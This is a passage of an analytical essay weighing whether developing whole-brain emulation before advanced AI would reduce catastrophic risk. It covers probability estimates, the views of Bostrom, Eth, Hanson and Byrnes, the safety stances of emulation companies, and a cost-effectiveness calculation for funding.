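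Let $p_E$ be the chance that the arrival of emulations leads to catastrophe, $p_A$ the chance that AI does if people face it alone, and $p_A'$ the chance if emulations are there to help. Building emulations first is safer overall if

$$1 - (1 - p_E)(1 - p_A') < p_A$$

Suppose $p_A$ is 30% and $p_E$ is 10%. Emulations would then have to reduce the risk from AI to less than about 22% to be worth having first. If they reduced it to 15%, the total risk would be 23.5%.

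That calculation assumes that a push for emulation succeeds. If the push could instead produce brain-inspired AI with a 40% risk of catastrophe, it would need more than about a 61% chance of ending in emulation to bring the overall risk below the original 30%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why someone can think emulations are fairly safe and still oppose trying to build them.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought emulations would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but that their effect on the total risk was unclear. He gave reasons to expect them to make the second transition, from emulations to AI, safer. Its effects would be less sudden in a world that already had many fast digital minds, and those minds would be closer in ability to the AI they had to control. The group that built the first emulations might also have a long enough lead to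 develop AI without rushing. But 80,000 Hours warns that digital people would not age or die, so the first ones could fix their values for a very long time.

Eth is more confident, arguing that an unsafe emulation would probably not take over quickly, since none of the seven billion human-level minds already in the world had done so. Most of the risk would come in the second transition, which Eth thinks clever, ethical emulations would be the best people to handle. If they couldn't make AI safe, ordinary humans would be even less likely to. They could also give AI far more feedback about human values because they would think much faster.

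People might choose unusually ethical individuals to upload, but Eth concedes that they might not keep doing so. If companies copied whichever emulations earned the most, profit would matter more than ethics. Hanson expects such emulations to be patient, careful and law-abiding, which would help safety. But he also expects a much more competitive economy, where firms might neglect it.

Eth's case also depends heavily on speed, using Hanson's estimate that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times faster than people. The memo gives an estimated limit of about five times human speed with current networks of chips. Chips must update the model every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, so at five times human speed each update has to finish in 20 microseconds. Calculating the neurons' activity takes about 11 microseconds. At ten times human speed, each update would have to finish in 10 microseconds,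 which is less than that calculation alone takes.

The memo also estimates that 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations. Special hardware might raise the limits on both their number and their speed, but the first emulations would be few and expensive, and would not think very fast.

### Pressing ahead with full emulation

Supporters of developing emulation first hope that a concentrated effort could get humanity past the dangerous middle of Eth's curve before anyone builds unsafe AI. In May 2023, Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies, brought thirty researchers to Oxfordshire to discuss this. The organisers set three conditions: AGI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation greatly, and the acceleration must not create other serious risks.

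The first two conditions now look hard to meet. A speaker from Nectome, a brain preservation company, thought someone could upload a human within five years, after a scan that took less than a year and cost under $100 million. Schons's more recent cost estimate for a first human connectome is about a thousand times higher. More than three of those five years have passed, and nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. Another speaker, the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart, had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five.

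The workshop's prizes show how little money the field had. Participants voted to give $3,000 to a survey of scanning methods, $2,000 to a plan for emulating the simplest possible set of neurons, and $1,000 to a study of how brain-computer interfaces could help AI safety. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* reports that 60 experts attended a follow-up in California in May 2024.

Spillover is a problem for the third condition, because a half-finished project could reveal the brain's learning rule to AI developers. Eth suggested avoiding this by developing nanoscale probes, tiny devices that could record what happens inside the synapses of a living brain. Eth thinks emulation is unlikely to succeed without them, because so much of the brain's processing happens at that scale. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap proposes doing without them, by combining scans of dead tissue with laboratory experiments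 on neurons. Developers of brain-inspired AI might not need the probes, because they could invent whatever they couldn't measure. Better probes should therefore help emulation more than they help brain-inspired AI.

The distinction is clever but has become less convincing, because ordinary methods have still not revealed how the cortex learns, so developers of brain-inspired AI might need the probes too. A device that could record synapses changing in a living brain would be ideal for finding the learning rule.

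A rushed project could also harm the copies themselves. Foresight Institute's report lists failed uploads and the mistreatment of conscious emulations among the ethical dangers, and calls for standards for recognising sentience in emulations. An incomplete copy might suffer without being able to tell anyone what was wrong.

### What Eon and Flourish have published about safety

Eon Systems presents emulation as a solution to AI safety. Its *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* states this aim in its title. The company lists Sandberg, Hanson and Kording among its advisers. It claims in an early 2026 version of its homepage, *Upload the Human*, that "a digital human is aligned by definition" and describes its plan as the only credible path to aligned superintelligence.

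Even if a true copy of a human were safe, someone would still have to show that a given program was a true copy. Eon reports that its AI predicts how neurons fire from their anatomy with 70% accuracy, and says that closing the gap is "a data problem, not a science problem". Eon plans to fill a connectome with neuron models that have learned from recordings. This uses machine learning to fill gaps in the copy, so the claim of safety is weakest for the kind of copy Eon expects to make first.

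Eon's homepage gives no standard that a copy must meet before anyone runs it, and describes no way of keeping dangerous findings from AI developers. Eon forecasts that an upload will cost $7 million in the second year and $100,000 in the sixth. Along the way it expects income from "AI licensing", among other sources, but the homepage doesn't explain what Eon would license or to whom.

Flourish does not appear to have published a safety policy either. It wants to find the brain's core algorithm and put it into AI, so spillover would be deliberate. According to SiliconANGLE, its backers include GV, an investment arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Alphabet could use the algorithm immediately. A useful policy would cover what Flourish would do if it found the algorithm, including who would see it and what goals the first machines would have.

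Others have paid more attention to ethics. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes emulation, has a framework that covers personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. In September 2026, a European ethics advisory group made five recommendations on combining AI with neuroscience, which concern people's brain data, their rights, and Europe's capacity to govern the technology (ERA Portal Austria, 2026). They would protect people whose brains researchers record, but none addresses the risk that a discovery about learning could make AI more dangerous.

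### Mapping the innate drives first

Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, proposes that scientists work out the hypothalamus and brainstem, especially the circuits behind human social instincts, long before the cortex's learning rule. If the learning rule came first, developers would have an algorithm capable of general intelligence but wouldn't know how to make it compassionate, even if they wanted to.

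Byrnes says neuroscience is currently going in that opposite order. According to him, nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and other learning structures. They ask how a reward changes what an animal has learned, whereas he wants to know how the brain calculates the reward. He says scientists have studied the hypothalamus closely only where it bears on a well-known disease, as with hunger and obesity.

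Byrnes thinks better wiring maps would help the research he wants to come first. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, while a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would show hundreds of unusual circuits that each do a particular job. He would prefer human data because he suspects that human social drives differ even from those of chimpanzees.

Such a project could start small, since the human hypothalamus takes up about four cubic centimetres, or a three-hundredth of the brain. If costs rose in proportion to volume, Schons's figure of $100 billion for a whole human connectome would imply roughly $330 million for the hypothalamus. The brainstem is larger and would cost extra. A map alone would not be enough, because these regions rely heavily on neuropeptides. Byrnes agrees, and wants the maps to show which cells make and detect neuropeptides, with experiments to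 follow.

A brain's drives may be useful only to a brain-like learner, which is a serious difficulty for this research. Nobody knows how to connect a hypothalamic circuit to a language model, and if ordinary AI becomes superintelligent first, maps of such circuits may come too late to matter. Byrnes answers that language models will stop short of transforming the world and that brain-like AI is the real danger. He could well be wrong, but then the maps would do little harm and would still help medicine. Even if he is right, developers would have to want to use the findings, and some might prefer an obedient machine to a compassionate one.

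The same tools would work on the cortex. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, wants to make the technology available across biology. Wider access should speed up the study of innate drives, but researchers would be free to use the tools for other work too.

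Byrnes also thinks a complete human connectome could help emulation. If researchers already had one when they worked out how the brain learns, an emulation might follow brain-like AI soon enough to matter. But he admits that it could still take years, because a person's memories might be hard to translate into a form that suits computer chips, and an adult mind has spent a lifetime controlling a particular body. He also doubts that Eon can turn its maps into working emulations, though he supports its scanning.

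### Withholding work on learning rules

If the cortex's learning rule is the most dangerous part of the brain's methods, funders could decline to pay for measuring it, and laboratories could agree not to publish their findings. Byrnes gives the main reason for delay, which is that people would have more time to learn how to control the resulting machines before someone understands the cortex. At the 2023 workshop, Thiergart also argued for keeping technical insights from emulation research confidential.

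Eth generally opposes trying to slow risky research down. Many people already work on it, they have strong interests in continuing, and calls to stop could make them dismiss all talk of safety. If the cautious researchers were the only ones to withdraw, the least cautious would do the work. Eth would put the effort into safeguards instead, where a few extra people make more difference.

This argument is strong for AI and for neuroscience as a whole, where many laboratories study how memories form over hours and days. It is weaker for emulation research, a small field in which most projects still leave out long-term learning. A few funders could decide whether those projects include it. But they couldn't stop other laboratories from finding the learning rule, and they couldn't stop Flourish, whose $500 million does not depend on cautious funders.

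Nobody could build a learning emulation without this research, so supporters of withholding it would have to give up or postpone full emulation. They would also hold back work that might help people with memory disorders. A more limited policy would let the research continue but require each project to decide in advance who would see a complete learning rule. This would take little effort now and be much harder to arrange after a discovery.

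### Using neuroscience to make AI safer

Researchers could also study the brain for ideas that make existing AI safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* starts from the observation that people are the only known generally intelligent agents, and that they usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore without disaster and cooperate. Its proposals include:

- training AI to process information more as brains do, for instance by adjusting it to match brain recordings
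- building more reliable senses and movement by imitating brains and bodies
- applying the methods of neuroscience to the inside of AI systems
- scaling up designs based on theories of human thought

Several of these would also make AI more capable. A robot that copes better with unfamiliar surroundings is safer, but it is also more useful for any purpose, including a harmful one. Moving AI slightly closer to the brain might make it less safe, if Eth's curve is right. The paper traces people's good qualities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms, so scientists who took that literally would study what Byrnes wants left until last.

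The proposals don't all carry the same risk, though, and funders can choose among them. Tools for examining a network do not directly make it cleverer. The chip study showed that such tools can mislead, but researchers can check them on artificial networks. Work on innate drives also fits this programme, and Asterisk predicts that some of the most relevant insights for alignment will come from studying how the steering subsystem guides the learner. These two kinds of project seem the best candidates for safety funding.

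### Spending the money elsewhere

The 2026 memo favors spending most of the money on something other than emulation. It predicts that AI will reach human level first, and that even with that AI's help, a human emulation would take at least another six months, and probably over a year. Emulations could then affect the outcome only if governments halted AI development while someone built them.

The memo estimates what $100 million spent now would achieve in that case. It might bring emulations forward by about 0.3 months, because advanced AI would redo most of the earlier work anyway. This would matter only if the halt collapsed during the time saved. If emulations take $T$ months to build, the halt has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month, and the money saves $\Delta$ months, the chance of that is about

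$$P \approx h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT}$$

A very stable halt would last until the emulations were ready anyway, and a very fragile one would collapse long before then. The chance is highest, at $\Delta/(eT)$, when $h = 1/T$. With $T = 12$ and $\Delta = 0.3$, that is about 0.9%. The author reduces it to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

The author then assumes a 1% chance that governments agree to a halt and emulations turn out to be useful for safety. In that case, having them in time might reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying the three figures gives

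$$0.003 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

so $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

Supporters of emulation can fairly object that the 1% is a guess. If the chance were 10%, the benefit would be ten times as large. The estimate also leaves out scientific and medical benefits and any harm from spillover. But even a tenfold larger benefit would still be only three in 100,000, and a funder would have to compare that with what $100 million could do if spent directly on AI safety.

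The author estimates that a $10 million grant would save half as much time as a $100 million one, so each dollar would achieve five times as much, and thinks the smaller grant might be worth making. The calculation covers only what a finished emulation could do during a halt, so it doesn't count against mapping the innate drives, which could be useful even if nobody ever emulated a human.
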